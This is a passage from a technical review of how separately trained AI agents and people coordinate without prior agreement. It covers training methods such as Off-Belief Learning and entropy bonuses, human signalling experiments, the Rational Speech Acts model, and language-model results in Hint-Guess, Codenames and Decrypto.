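However, a fully grounded agent misses reasonable inferences, such as that a partner who passes up a good-looking move probably knows something the agent doesn't. Developers can recover such inferences by running the method again with the grounded policy as the new reference policy. The resulting level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts and avoiding bad moves, and higher levels add further steps of this reasoning. In theory each level still has a unique solution, but in the Cat and Dog experiment separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, because some situations came up so rarely in training that errors built up.

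The proof also requires the players to take turns. If they move at the same time, neither has a past action to interpret, and in a one-turn game the method is identical to self-play. The researchers suggest treating simultaneous moves as consecutive but hidden from the other player. In a single turn at the narrow passage, the "second" car would then assume that the first had gone or waited at random. Going and waiting would look equally good to it, and therefore to the first car, so both would in effect toss private coins, which is better than following clashing conventions but no better than having no method.

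### Making agents more random during training

A simpler way to prevent arbitrary codes is to reward agents for acting randomly while they learn. Many training programs already include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, so that it keeps exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) proves that a large enough bonus leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy respects all the game's symmetries. With such a bonus, an agent that commits to either light code loses more in bonus than it gains in reward, so training leads to one solution instead of two competing ones. After training, the developer removes the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action.

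The theorem covers an idealised learner that keeps separate probabilities for every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to cover learning in finite steps from noisy estimates, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof.

In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score of an ordinary self-play method from 15.45 to 24.45. The researchers' own version of Off-Belief Learning reached 24.30. The larger bonus barely affected self-play scores, so developers who tested each agent only with copies of itself would have had little reason to try it.

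However, Forkel and colleagues also found games in which the method fails. In their version of Cat and Dog, Bob gets 1 for quitting. If showing the animal subtracts 3 from the reward, agents trained with a large bonus learn to show it and earn 7. If it subtracts 8, these agents quit, even though showing the animal would still earn 2, compared with 1 if Alice quits. With that penalty, showing the animal is better than quitting only if Bob then earns more than 9 of the possible 10 on average. During training, Bob acts too randomly for that, even when he can see the animal. So a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes can also keep agents from learning plans that need a reliable partner. In Yokai, separately trained agents became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could hardly learn to play.

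### Training with varied partners

All these methods are meant to lead separately trained agents to the same convention. Developers can instead expose an agent to many conventions during training, so that it learns to adjust to whichever one it meets. In fictitious co-play, for example, an agent trains with self-play agents from different runs and stages of training. Other methods generate partners with a statistical model, mix in random behaviour or vary the environment.

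Such partners may still be too much alike, or vary in ways that don't matter. State-Blocked Coordination, which Kang, Lee and colleagues presented in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), is a way to produce more useful variety. In each round of training, the program selects a situation, such as standing on a certain square, and penalises the partners for coming close to it, so they must find another way to do the task. The main agent trains with these partners about half the time and with copies of itself the other half. It receives the normal reward and no information about what its partners are avoiding. Over time, the program less often blocks situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up an ingredient in a cooking game, because the main agent learns little from partners that cannot do the task.

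In one test, four agents started at the centre of a 5-by-5 grid and each had to go to a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations, so separately trained teams rarely choose the same one. The table shows average scores for three of the methods.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987.0 | 236.3 |
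| State-Blocked Coordination | 982.0 | 957.2 |

Fictitious co-play was the best of the earlier methods in this test. Kang and colleagues also had agents prepare meals together in the first version of the cooking game Overcooked. In the four kitchens where cross-play is difficult, State-Blocked agents had the highest cross-play scores, from 160 to 316, compared with 107 to 227 for the best rival in each kitchen. In Counter Circuit, their score still fell from 246 in self-play to 168 in cross-play. When the researchers left out the partners with blocked situations, the cross-play score there dropped to 38, so most of the gain came from those partners. State-Blocked agents also did best in a study with 40 human partners.

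In both games, agents can see everything that happens. An agent can watch where its partner is heading and go elsewhere, which may be why exposure to many conventions helped so much. When agents can't observe their partners, the result depends on which partners are in the training population. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained with self-play partners in the lever game would learn to choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1, because none of its partners ever pulls the tenth. Two such agents would earn about 0.11 on average, although they could earn 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever.

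### What the methods require and how they rank

Other-Play works only if the developer can list the game's symmetries. This is easy for card colours, but real streets are rarely exactly symmetrical. If a game has no symmetries, Other-Play has the same objective as self-play. A program exists to search for symmetries, but Forkel and colleagues note that it finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

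Off-Belief Learning doesn't have this problem, but it needs a simulator. During training, the program repeatedly generates a past that fits what the agent has seen and continues play from there, which is impossible with recordings of real traffic alone. Training is also slow. A single run of six levels for two-player Hanabi took Forkel and colleagues more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a little over 40 for ordinary self-play with a large entropy bonus. Training with varied partners is hard because no one knows which partners would represent those an agent will meet.

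The methods of 2020 and 2021 are no longer the strongest overall. As the Hanabi result shows, ordinary self-play with one changed setting can now match or beat Off-Belief Learning. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that strategies written as programs by the best language models scored higher in cross-play than Other-Play in every setting they compared in Yokai and Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. In Hanabi, though, such programs scored lower in cross-play than the best agents from specialised training.

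### Excessive caution

An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions may also miss useful ones. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and treat it as an open problem.

One cause is that these methods ignore names. In a simplified version of Hanabi, programs written by language models coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in their usual order. Traditional methods cannot use this clue, so they play safe and score lower. Schelling's players, many of whom relied on alphabetical order, would have had the same advantage as the programs.

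Agents may also fail to learn from earlier rounds with the same partner. Suppose Alice and Bob play Cat and Dog ten times and always see the animal at the end of a round. In the first round Alice turns on the light for a cat, and Bob, who doesn't yet know what the light means, quits for 0.5. Once they see the cat, they can adopt "on for cat" and earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Showing the animal every time would earn 50. Even over two rounds, forming the code would earn slightly more than showing the animal, 10.5 rather than 10. But a grounded Off-Belief agent would still interpret the light in round ten as if Alice had used it at random, so it could never benefit from the code.

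Other-Play allows such a code, because it applies one relabelling to the whole game and agents can build on a precedent set in earlier rounds. But Alice and Bob must both take the first round as fixing the code, and Other-Play favours neither keeping the code nor reversing it, just as it favours neither repeating nor switching in the two-round lever game. Chirra and colleagues report that, in practice, existing methods produce fixed strategies that don't support forming conventions with a new partner.

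Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination less harmful than relying on a code the partner doesn't share, as language models often do in Cat and Dog. This seems right for a single meeting, where a misread light loses 10 and showing the animal earns 5. The case for caution weakens as the number of meetings grows, because the agents take the losses from forming a code only once and can use it in every later round.

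## How a clue gets its meaning on the spot

The light in Cat and Dog is useless between strangers because its two possible codes are equally good. With other signals, one reading would serve both sides better than the rest. If both sides can see this, they can use that reading without having agreed on it, and drop it as soon as the situation changes. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) tested whether people can do this with a signal as plain as a white disc.

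### Bananas and scorpions

Twenty-two students at the University of Warwick played a computer game in pairs. Both players saw the same three boxes from opposite sides, and each box held a banana or a scorpion. Only the sender could see inside the boxes, and only the receiver could open them. The players' shared goal was to find as many bananas as possible and avoid scorpions. They could communicate only through white tokens, which the sender placed on boxes. The receiver then chose which boxes to open, using one axe per box.

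Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas and scorpions there were, but not where they were. The sender always saw the shadows, but in half the scenes a wall hid them from the receiver, which the sender could see. The experimenters also varied the numbers of tokens, bananas and axes between one and two, which, with the wall present or absent, made 16 kinds of scene. Each player met every kind four times over 64 trials, half of them as sender and half as receiver, with a new anonymous partner drawn at random each time.

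When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95 percent of the time. Now suppose there are two bananas, the receiver has two axes and the sender still has only one token. If the token means "banana", the receiver can safely open only the marked box, because one of the other two holds the scorpion, so the pair gets one banana. If the token means "scorpion", the receiver opens the two unmarked boxes and the pair gets both bananas. Marking the scorpion is better, as long as both players know there are two bananas.

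With the wall blocking the shadows, the receiver has to treat one banana and two bananas as equally likely, since both were equally common. If a banana adds 1 to the payoff and a scorpion subtracts s, then using the token to mark a banana always yields 1. When the token marks a scorpion instead, the receiver opens both unmarked boxes and finds two bananas half the time, and a banana and a scorpion the other half. The average payoff is then 1.5 − s/2, which is below 1 whenever a scorpion subtracts more than a banana adds. In that case the token should go back to marking a banana.

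With one axe, the receiver gets one banana under either code. The banana code means opening the marked box, and the scorpion code means opening either unmarked one. If people prefer one code here, the preference must come from something other than the payoffs, such as a habit of pointing at what one wants.

The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion. All four scenes had two bananas and one scorpion.

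| Scene | With live partners and feedback | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes, no wall | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes, no wall | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, wall | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe, no wall | 32% | 38% |

With live partners, the same token on the same box could mean "open this" in one trial and "avoid this" in the next. Receivers adjusted their choices in a similar way. The result for the wall is less clear. Misyak and colleagues argue that senders did not simply follow their private knowledge, and the drop from 91 to 48 percent supports this. But senders still relied on a fact their partner could not see on nearly half of these trials.

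### What practice and feedback explain

The first-trial results suggest that players did not learn the scorpion code from a convention built up within their group. Such a convention could have formed even though partners changed on every trial, because they all came from the same group and each pair watched the chosen boxes open. But the first time players met a scene with two bananas, one token and two axes, the code was already the most common choice for both senders and receivers, and they did not use it significantly more often later. The practice trials could not have taught it either, because they had only one banana and so favoured putting the token on the banana. However, most players had seen other scenes before this one, and each had only one first trial in each role, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

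A second experiment (last column of the table) removed live interaction and feedback. Sixteen senders placed tokens in one session, sixteen other students responded to the recorded signals on a different day, and nobody learned what the chosen boxes held. Senders still marked the scorpion more often when doing so was useful than in the other scenes, so feedback is not necessary for the reversal. Receivers were less sure. In the scene that favoured the scorpion code, they opened both unmarked boxes 45 percent of the time and the marked box 33 percent of the time. The rest of the time they did something else, such as opening just one unmarked box.

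A pair of strangers would do poorly at these rates. Senders marked the scorpion 56 percent of the time and a banana 42 percent. If their choices were independent of the receivers', a pair used the same code with probability 0.56 × 0.45 + 0.42 × 0.33, or about 39 percent, and opposite codes, which always uncover the scorpion, with probability 0.56 × 0.33 + 0.42 × 0.45, or about 37 percent. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can find the better reading without feedback, though they do not do so reliably. Misyak and colleagues changed several things between the two experiments, so feedback may not be the only reason the live players did so much better.

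### Joint inference and virtual bargaining

Misyak and colleagues call the players' reasoning joint inference. Both players use their common ground to work out which reading of a signal would serve them best, and then use that reading. The researchers treat joint inference as a case of virtual bargaining, a broader theory that people act on what they would agree to do if they could negotiate.

*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) explains the reasoning in the box game. Each player first sets aside private knowledge and keeps what both can assume: the boxes, the visible shadows, the number of tokens and axes, and the shared aim. Each then considers how token positions could stand for the boxes' contents. With one scorpion and three boxes, there are six one-to-one codes, all carrying the same information. One is to mark the box to the right of the scorpion, or the first box if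 the scorpion is in the last. But two people who could talk beforehand would be unlikely to choose that code, because "mark the scorpion" is simpler, works for any number of boxes and is harder to mix up. Since both players can work out which code they would have chosen, they can each use it without talking.

This is team reasoning applied to meanings instead of actions, and it likewise avoids an endless chain of mutual prediction. *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, a paper on virtual bargaining, gives the example of someone who points vaguely and asks, "Can you pass me that one?" The speaker and hearer can't settle what "that one" means by predicting each other's reading. Further talk may help, but the hearer has to interpret that too. They can stop predicting if they ask instead which reading would work best for both of them.

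Critics doubt that an imaginary agreement gives anyone a reason to act. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If the players never made a bargain, neither has rational grounds to expect the other to keep it.

The objection is much weaker if the sender has evidence about how receivers behave. Suppose the receiver uses the scorpion code with probability q and the banana code otherwise. In the scene with two bananas, two axes and no wall, marking the scorpion earns 2q − s(1 − q) on average, and marking a banana earns 1 − qs. The difference is (2q − 1)(1 + s), so the sender should mark the scorpion whenever q is above one half, however bad scorpions are. Among receivers in the second experiment who followed one of the two codes, about 58 percent followed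 the scorpion code. A sender who knew this would not need an imaginary contract. But a sender facing an unfamiliar AI system has no such figure, and virtual bargaining helps only if that system reasons that way too.

The theory also allows a receiver to understand a signal without believing it. Chater imagines two enemies playing the box game. Both would see that a token on a box would mean "banana" if they were cooperating, so the sender could use it to deceive. Joint inference can therefore give strangers a common language even when their interests conflict, but their messages may still be false.

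### The Rational Speech Acts model

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced a more mathematical account in 2012, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model. A speaker and a listener reason about each other by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone observes its effect. The reasoning starts from an imaginary listener who takes every signal literally. For a signal u and a possible meaning m:

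- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) · P(m)
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(m | u) − c(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) · P(m)

The sign ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1. P(m) is the probability of the meaning before any signal, and ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the signal is literally true of the meaning and 0 if not. c(u) is the cost of the signal, and α controls how strongly the speaker prefers informative signals.

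Suppose a red van, a red taxi and a white taxi are parked together. A friend who wants to tell you which one to take can say only "red", "white", "van" or "taxi", and says "red". Assume that the four words are equally easy to say, that α is 1, and that each vehicle was equally likely to be the right one before your friend spoke.

| Vehicle | Literal listener's belief after "red" | Chance that the speaker says "red" for it | Your final belief |
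|---|---|---|---|
| Red van | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Red taxi | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| White taxi | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If your friend meant the red van, they could have said "van", which fits only one vehicle and is therefore twice as good as "red". If they meant the red taxi, "red" and "taxi" are equally good, since each fits two vehicles. So "red" suggests the taxi, although it literally fits the van just as well. With α at 4, your belief that they meant the red taxi rises to about 0.89.

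The model works well here because both sides know the words, but it works poorly for a token with no fixed meaning. If the token literally means "banana", the literal listener rules out a scorpion in the marked box, so the speaker never marks the scorpion's box. If the token has no literal meaning, every box stays equally likely to hold the scorpion at every level of reasoning.

Later versions of the model let the listener be unsure whether the speaker uses the scorpion code or the banana code. Take a scene with one scorpion and two bananas, and let σ be the probability the listener assigns to the scorpion code. A speaker with the scorpion code always marks the scorpion, and one with the banana code marks either banana at random. The listener therefore believes that the scorpion is in the marked box with probability σ, and in each of the other two with probability (1 − σ)/2. A speaker who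 wants to reveal the scorpion's location should mark it if σ is above one third. So the speaker may choose the scorpion code even if the listener thinks the banana code is more likely, because the scorpion code is more precise.

The two accounts still differ on how the number of axes should affect the sender's choice. Taking away one of the receiver's axes doesn't change how well a token reveals the scorpion's position, so a speaker who cares only about information should keep marking the scorpion. In the live experiment, however, senders' rate of marking it fell from 91 percent to 32 percent. Joint inference explains the drop better because it compares codes by the bananas they bring. But with one axe the payoffs are tied, so it does not predict a strong preference for the banana code. The 68 to 32 split in favor of that code fits a weak habit better than a decisive reason.

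Modellers can narrow this gap by having the speaker choose signals that maximise the shared reward rather than the information conveyed. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) built a model called the Imagined We, in which cooperating agents interpret ambiguous signals by considering what would help them reach a common goal. In simulations, the model did well even when agents used very few levels of reasoning about each other, because shared knowledge and the assumption of cooperation resolved much of the ambiguity.

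A developer can program Rational Speech Acts today, once someone has chosen the literal meanings or the probabilities of the codes. Virtual bargaining does not need those choices, but it has no general formula for what two parties would agree on. Chater concedes that the general problem is probably no easier than understanding human intelligence as a whole.

### Language models in Hint-Guess

Hint-Guess is a card game that tests similar reasoning in machines. Every card has a number and a letter, and both players know both hands. One of the guesser's cards is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows a card from their own hand, and the guesser then picks a card. Both win if the guesser picks the target.

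In the easiest case, the hinter holds a copy of the target and shows it. In other cases, the hinter can show a similar card. Hinting is harder when neither of the hinter's cards resembles the target, as when the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the hinter holds 1C and 3C, and the target is 2B. Showing 1C would point to 1A, because they share a number, so the hinter shows 3C. The guesser reasons that a hinter who wanted 1A would have shown 1C, and picks 2B. As with the red taxi, the hint gets its meaning from the alternative that the hinter did not show.

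Hayler and colleagues had four language models play together: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each hinter played 12 games of each type. In games that required only an exact match, only similarity or only exclusion, every hint was the one a person would give, and the pairs won every game. In games that required both similarity and exclusion, as in the example, 94 percent of hints were human-like, and Grok gave all the others. The pairs won 92 percent of these games. Without practice or knowledge of one another's habits, the models came close to the success that joint inference should make possible.

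The models sometimes failed in games that a person would find trivial. In one, Grok showed a copy of the target, 1B. GPT-5.4 worked out a code that could distinguish four of its five cards, but 1B did not stand for itself in that code, so GPT-5.4 guessed 1A. In another, Claude showed a copy of the target, 1C. Grok sorted both hands and matched the cards by position. Claude's card was second in its hand, so Grok guessed the second card in its own hand, 2A.

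Both guessers had roughly followed virtual bargaining by asking which code would serve the pair best. Their codes were more powerful than "pick the matching card" and would have worked well if the hinter had used them. The students in the box game also replaced an obvious code with a more powerful one, but theirs took only a few words to describe. An agent looking for the best code therefore also has to judge which improvements its partner will think of, and use only those.

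Models that wrote their strategy as a program before the game did much worse. GPT-5.4's program removed duplicates from both hands, sorted the cards and paired them by position, on the grounds that another program would probably do the same. None of the programs used exclusion. Hayler and colleagues did not test why, but a program has to cover every possible deal, so a complete code may look better than a natural hint that sometimes leaves the guesser unsure.

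### Odd moves that explain themselves

Some actions become messages because they would otherwise make no sense. Hengyuan Hu, Samuel Sokota and colleagues call such an action a self-explaining deviation, and in 2022 they introduced a game to illustrate it. Bob has a lever that releases a hidden object, either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice stands above and can see which it is, but she can only jump or stay put. Bob sees whether she jumps, then decides whether to pull the lever. The pair earns a small reward if she jumps and he releases a trampoline.

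If Bob normally leaves the lever alone, jumping looks foolish. But because Alice would not jump towards a tiger, Bob can infer that she has seen a trampoline and is counting on him to release it, so he pulls the lever.

Alice and Bob must each trust the other's reasoning a great deal for this to work. Suppose that landing on the trampoline scores 1, jumping without it scores -10, releasing the tiger scores -100 and doing nothing scores 0. If Alice sees a trampoline, she should jump only if she thinks the probability that Bob will pull is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Once she has jumped, Bob should pull only if he is more than 89 percent sure that she saw a trampoline.

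The same numbers show why an odd move is a risky clue between strangers. Suppose the two objects are equally likely, and Alice always jumps for a trampoline but also jumps by mistake in a fraction e of tiger cases. The probability of a trampoline after a jump is then 1/(1 + e), which falls below Bob's threshold if e is above about 12 percent. A partner that knows Alice well can tell a deliberate odd move from a mistake, but a stranger has to guess how often agents like her make mistakes.

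Standard training methods tend to miss this solution. "Never jump, never pull" is an equilibrium, since Alice gains nothing by jumping alone and Bob gains nothing by pulling alone. Hayler and colleagues recount that two widely used algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, usually settled on it. Off-Belief Learning would have the same problem with the numbers above. A grounded Bob treats Alice's jump as random, so he still gives the tiger a probability of one half and doesn't pull. Alice foresees this and never jumps. Repeating the method at a higher level barely helps, because the new Bob learns from an Alice who avoids jumping whatever she sees.

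Several language models found the solution when they wrote programs for the game, and their programs worked with one another. Hayler and colleagues explain that the models considered changing both players' behaviour at once instead of improving one player at a time. The game also has only one sensible code, unlike Cat and Dog, because jumping for a tiger would be absurd. This may be why models that struggled with the light did well with the jump.

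### What must already be common ground

The partners in all these games had no shared history, but the experimenters made sure both knew the rules, the possible signals, the available actions and what each outcome was worth. The wall shows how much a single missing fact can matter.

*The Influence of Shared Visual Context on the Successful Emergence of Conventions* (Müller, Winters and Morin, 2019) reports an experiment in which pairs of people had to communicate colours using only black-and-white symbols, with no feedback from the experimenters. The receiver had to pick the target from four colours. Some senders saw all four, while others saw only the target. Pairs did better when the sender saw all four, and they kept their advantage when the researchers switched to another range of colours. The sender needs to know what the receiver might confuse with the target.

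The receiver also has to recognise the act as a message. *Virtual bargaining*, an early statement of the theory, contrasts a goalkeeper who looks at a defender with one who points. Goalkeepers usually kick where they are looking, so the look shows where the ball will probably go even if the defender doesn't think of it as a message. Pointing helps only if the defender sees it as pointing rather than a random wave. An agent that meets a stranger therefore does better to choose, when it can, an act that is useful even if nobody reads it as a signal, such as backing into a gap on a narrow street. Misyak and colleagues mention two islanders in Tierra del Fuego who held up large sticks and threw them aside when they met the explorer James Cook. Cook took this as a sign of peace, but throwing away a possible weapon made the islanders less dangerous whether or not he understood the gesture.

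Many clues depend on knowledge of the world beyond the scene. Chater describes a woman at a conference who sees a colleague arrive, points at her own name badge and then gestures across a crowded room. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there, but only because she knows that conferences have desks that hand out badges and assumes that the woman is trying to help. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like an order to go and register.

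*Semantic extension in a novel communication system is facilitated by salient shared associations* (Smith, Bowerman and Smith, 2025) tests how shared associations help people give signals new meanings. In the first experiment, 107 pairs of English speakers used geometric shapes as labels. Early on, each shape always appeared in the same colour for half the pairs, while the colours varied at random for the others. The players later had to use the shapes to convey colours, then objects and finally emotions. Consistent colours made it easier to use a shape to mean its colour. Players could then extend "pink" to a pig or "yellow" to happiness, but they varied more in how they linked colours to emotions, where the associations were less certain. Two AI systems with different word associations may not extend a signal to the same meaning.

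Partners also need similar ideas of what is simple. Chater points out that there are enormously many possible codes, but that this need not matter if both partners search them with the same biases, because neither will consider the strange ones. The Warwick students probably shared such biases, since they were about the same age and attended the same university. GPT-5.4 and Grok did not always share them, even though both could see the same cards. Joint inference thus replaces a shared history with what each partner has in common with people, or models, of the same kind.

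An agent's past can even mislead it. In *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions*, groups of people played a similar game with shared rewards, but different groups started with different kinds of scene. Each group developed conventions that suited its first scenes and later carried them into scenes where they no longer fitted. Suppose one fleet of robots has worked mainly with one banana per scene, and another mainly with two. If a sender from the second fleet puts its only token on the scorpion, a receiver from the first may open that box, even if both can see from the shadows that there are two bananas.

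## Clues between agents with different knowledge

The two robot fleets disagreed about a token although both could see how many bananas there were. Agents can disagree more easily about words, because each has its own sense of which ones belong together. The board game Codenames depends on this. There are twenty-five words on the table, and only one player on a team, the spymaster, knows which ones belong to that team. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "ocean, 2", and the guesser picks the two words that seem to fit the clue best. Some of the other words belong to the opposing team or to nobody, and picking one word, the assassin, loses the game immediately.

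Programs usually play Codenames with a word embedding, which gives every word a position in a many-dimensional space so that related words lie close together. The guesser picks the words nearest to the clue, and the spymaster looks for a clue whose nearest words belong to its own team. Two programs play very well together when they use the same embedding, but usually play badly when their embeddings differ, even though both use ordinary English.

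### Inferring how a partner uses words

Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, built agents that work out during the game what kind of partner they have. Each agent holds several models of its partner. A model combines an embedding with a level of reasoning, which determines, for example, whether a guesser only picks the nearest words or also works out what earlier clues ruled out. After each of the partner's moves a, the agent updates the probability of every model m by Bayes' rule:

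P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) · P(m)

Suppose the spymaster's clue is "ocean" and the guesser picks "wave". One model of the guesser gives "wave" a 60 percent chance, and another gives it 10 percent. If the spymaster considered the two models equally likely before the guess, the first now has a probability of 6/7, or about 86 percent. A second guess with the same 6-to-1 ratio raises it to about 97 percent. The spymaster then chooses the clue with the highest expected score across all models, weighted by their probabilities. A team word adds 1 point, an opponent's word subtracts 1, and the assassin subtracts as many points as all the team's words are worth together.

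A real partner may match none of the agent's models. If every model gave the partner's latest move a probability of zero, the agent could learn nothing more, so the researchers added random noise to the models to give every move some probability. They also tested agents that assumed no noise. All agents had the same four embeddings and reasoned only at the first level. Each pair played 500 games of a one-team version. The table shows average win rates when clues reached the partner unaltered, and it includes only the most successful of three types of guesser.

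| Adaptive agent | Partner's embedding | Best fixed program | Adaptive, no noise assumed | Adaptive, noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spymaster | Among the four | 0.926 | 0.960 | 0.860 |
| Spymaster | Not among them | 0.718 | 0.761 | 0.872 |
| Guesser | Among the four | 0.926 | 0.975 | 0.962 |
| Guesser | Not among them | 0.706 | 0.534 | 0.522 |

The second row is the most relevant to strangers. A spymaster that allowed for noise won 87 percent of games with unfamiliar guessers, compared with 72 percent for the best fixed program. The fixed programs had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers appear to have picked the best of the four for each partner after seeing the results. Two of the unfamiliar embeddings were closely related to ones the spymaster knew, but the gains were at least as large with the other two (from 61 to 80 percent and from 54 to 72 percent). Allowing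 for noise did lower the spymaster's win rate with familiar partners.

Adaptive guessers did worse than fixed programs with unfamiliar partners. Bills and colleagues think this is because a guesser learns less from each move than a spymaster does. The spymaster knows which words are right, so it can learn from a wrong guess how the partner associates words. The guesser has to infer both the hidden words and the spymaster's embedding from the clue. A driver who sees another car flash its headlights has the same difficulty if they know neither the code nor what the other driver wants.

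### Clues that outsiders cannot follow

Partners who share a past can use clues that mean nothing to anyone else. *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) studies this with a party game called Connections. One player, the setter, thinks of a word and reveals its first letter. A guesser then gives a clue to any word that starts with that letter. If another guesser works out the word and the setter doesn't, the setter has to reveal the next letter. Guessers therefore need clues that a partner will understand but the setter won't.

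"Speeds a chemical reaction" leads to "catalyst" for anyone who knows a little chemistry, which often includes the setter. "Sport I played in high school" leads to "badminton" only for someone who knows the speaker well, while others will think of baseball or basketball. A clue succeeds when the partner understands it and the setter does not. If each understands it with probability p, independently of the other, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. If a personal clue instead gives the partner a 90 percent chance and the setter 10 percent, it succeeds 81 percent of the time. But personal clues are harder to find for longer prefixes. Many people could give one for a word starting with "c", such as a clue about their pet, but hardly anyone could for a word starting with "cata".

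The evidence on AI agents is thin. The results cover only 19 words, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all three roles, so no two players shared an experience that the third lacked. The guessers gave 1,575 clues before the final guesses. The setter blocked 46 percent of them, the partner failed to get 47 percent, and only 7 percent won a letter. This is far below 25 percent, probably because copies of one model tend to understand and misunderstand the same clues. In one game, a clue to "xylograph" led both the setter and the partner to "xylography". Parikh and Ghosal also report that the agents adapted their clues when told about each other's profession or culture, but may be unable to discover this information on their own. They give no figures for this.

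The game Decrypto provides better evidence. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice draws a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one clue for each digit, pointing to the keyword with that number. Bob and Eve both hear the clues and try to guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then sees the code, so Eve gradually learns what each number is about. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two right ones by Eve, and win if they survive eight turns.

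The first experiments used simple programs based on two word embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec. Alice's program drew each clue from the K words most similar to the keyword. Raising K made the clues harder for Eve, but only a Bob with the same embedding as Alice could still read them. For example, "oil" is the 50th most similar word to "fire" in GloVe but is not among the first 1,000 in Word2Vec. With K above 128, most games between mixed pairs ended in miscommunication. A developer who tested only matching pairs would have seen only improvement as K rose.

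Lupu and colleagues also replayed ten games between people with an AI model in Bob's place. The human Bobs had made 11 wrong guesses. Claude 3.7 made about 13, GPT-4o about 17, and the embedding programs 20, the highest number possible. The test put the models at a disadvantage, because the human Alices had chosen their clues for another person and could not adjust them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

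In another test, models playing Alice had to predict Eve's guess. All but one predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, but she found it only about 52 percent of the time. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Emphasising in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. These models failed at the first step of joint inference, which is to set aside what only they know. They also failed to act on their prediction, since an Alice who expects Eve to succeed should choose different clues.

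### How much longer a message must be

Partners who agree on what a phrase can mean may still disagree on which meaning is likely. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) worked out how many extra bits a sender needs to be understood despite this disagreement.

If the sender and receiver assign the same probability p(m) to every meaning m, the sender can rank the meanings from most to least likely and send only the rank. The average message length is at most about the entropy, H(p) = Σ p(m) · log₂(1/p(m)), which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely meanings. But if the receiver ranks the meanings even slightly differently, it may decode every message incorrectly.

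The receiver may instead have different probabilities, q(m). The two sets of probabilities are α-close if p(m) ≤ α·q(m) and q(m) ≤ α·p(m) for every meaning m. The sender knows p and α but not q. Both sides share a dictionary that lists, for each meaning, one random string of every length. Short strings are ambiguous because many meanings share them. The receiver looks up the string and picks the meaning with the highest q among those listed for it. The sender chooses the shortest string for which the intended meaning is more than α² times as likely, according to p, as any other meaning of that string.

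The word "bank" shows why the factor has to be α². Suppose α is 4, and the sender intends the financial meaning, giving it a probability of 0.60 and the riverside meaning 0.04. The receiver's probabilities could be as low as 0.15 for the financial meaning and as high as 0.16 for the riverside one, so the receiver might choose the riverside meaning. To rule this out, the sender's probability for the intended meaning has to be more than α², or 16, times its probability for the other, and here it is only 15 times as high. If the sender gave the riverside meaning 0.03, the ratio would be 20. The receiver's probability for that meaning could then be at most 0.12, so the receiver would still choose the financial one.

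The same factor determines the length. The sender has to rule out every rival meaning with a probability of at least p(m)/α². There are fewer than α²/p(m) of these, since all the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional bit halves the chance that a given rival shares the string, so about log₂(α²/p(m)) bits remove most rivals, and two more are enough on average to remove the rest. Averaged over all meanings, the message is at most

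H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2

bits long. With 1,024 equally likely meanings and α = 4, this comes to 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 bits. Doubling α adds only two more.

*The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) proves that the 2 log₂ α extra bits are almost unavoidable if the receiver must never be wrong. In the paper's hardest case, there are about α² possible messages, and the receiver has already narrowed them down to about α. The sender doesn't know which ones are left, so it has to distinguish the right message from all α², which takes 2 log₂ α bits. If it knew, log₂ α bits would be enough.

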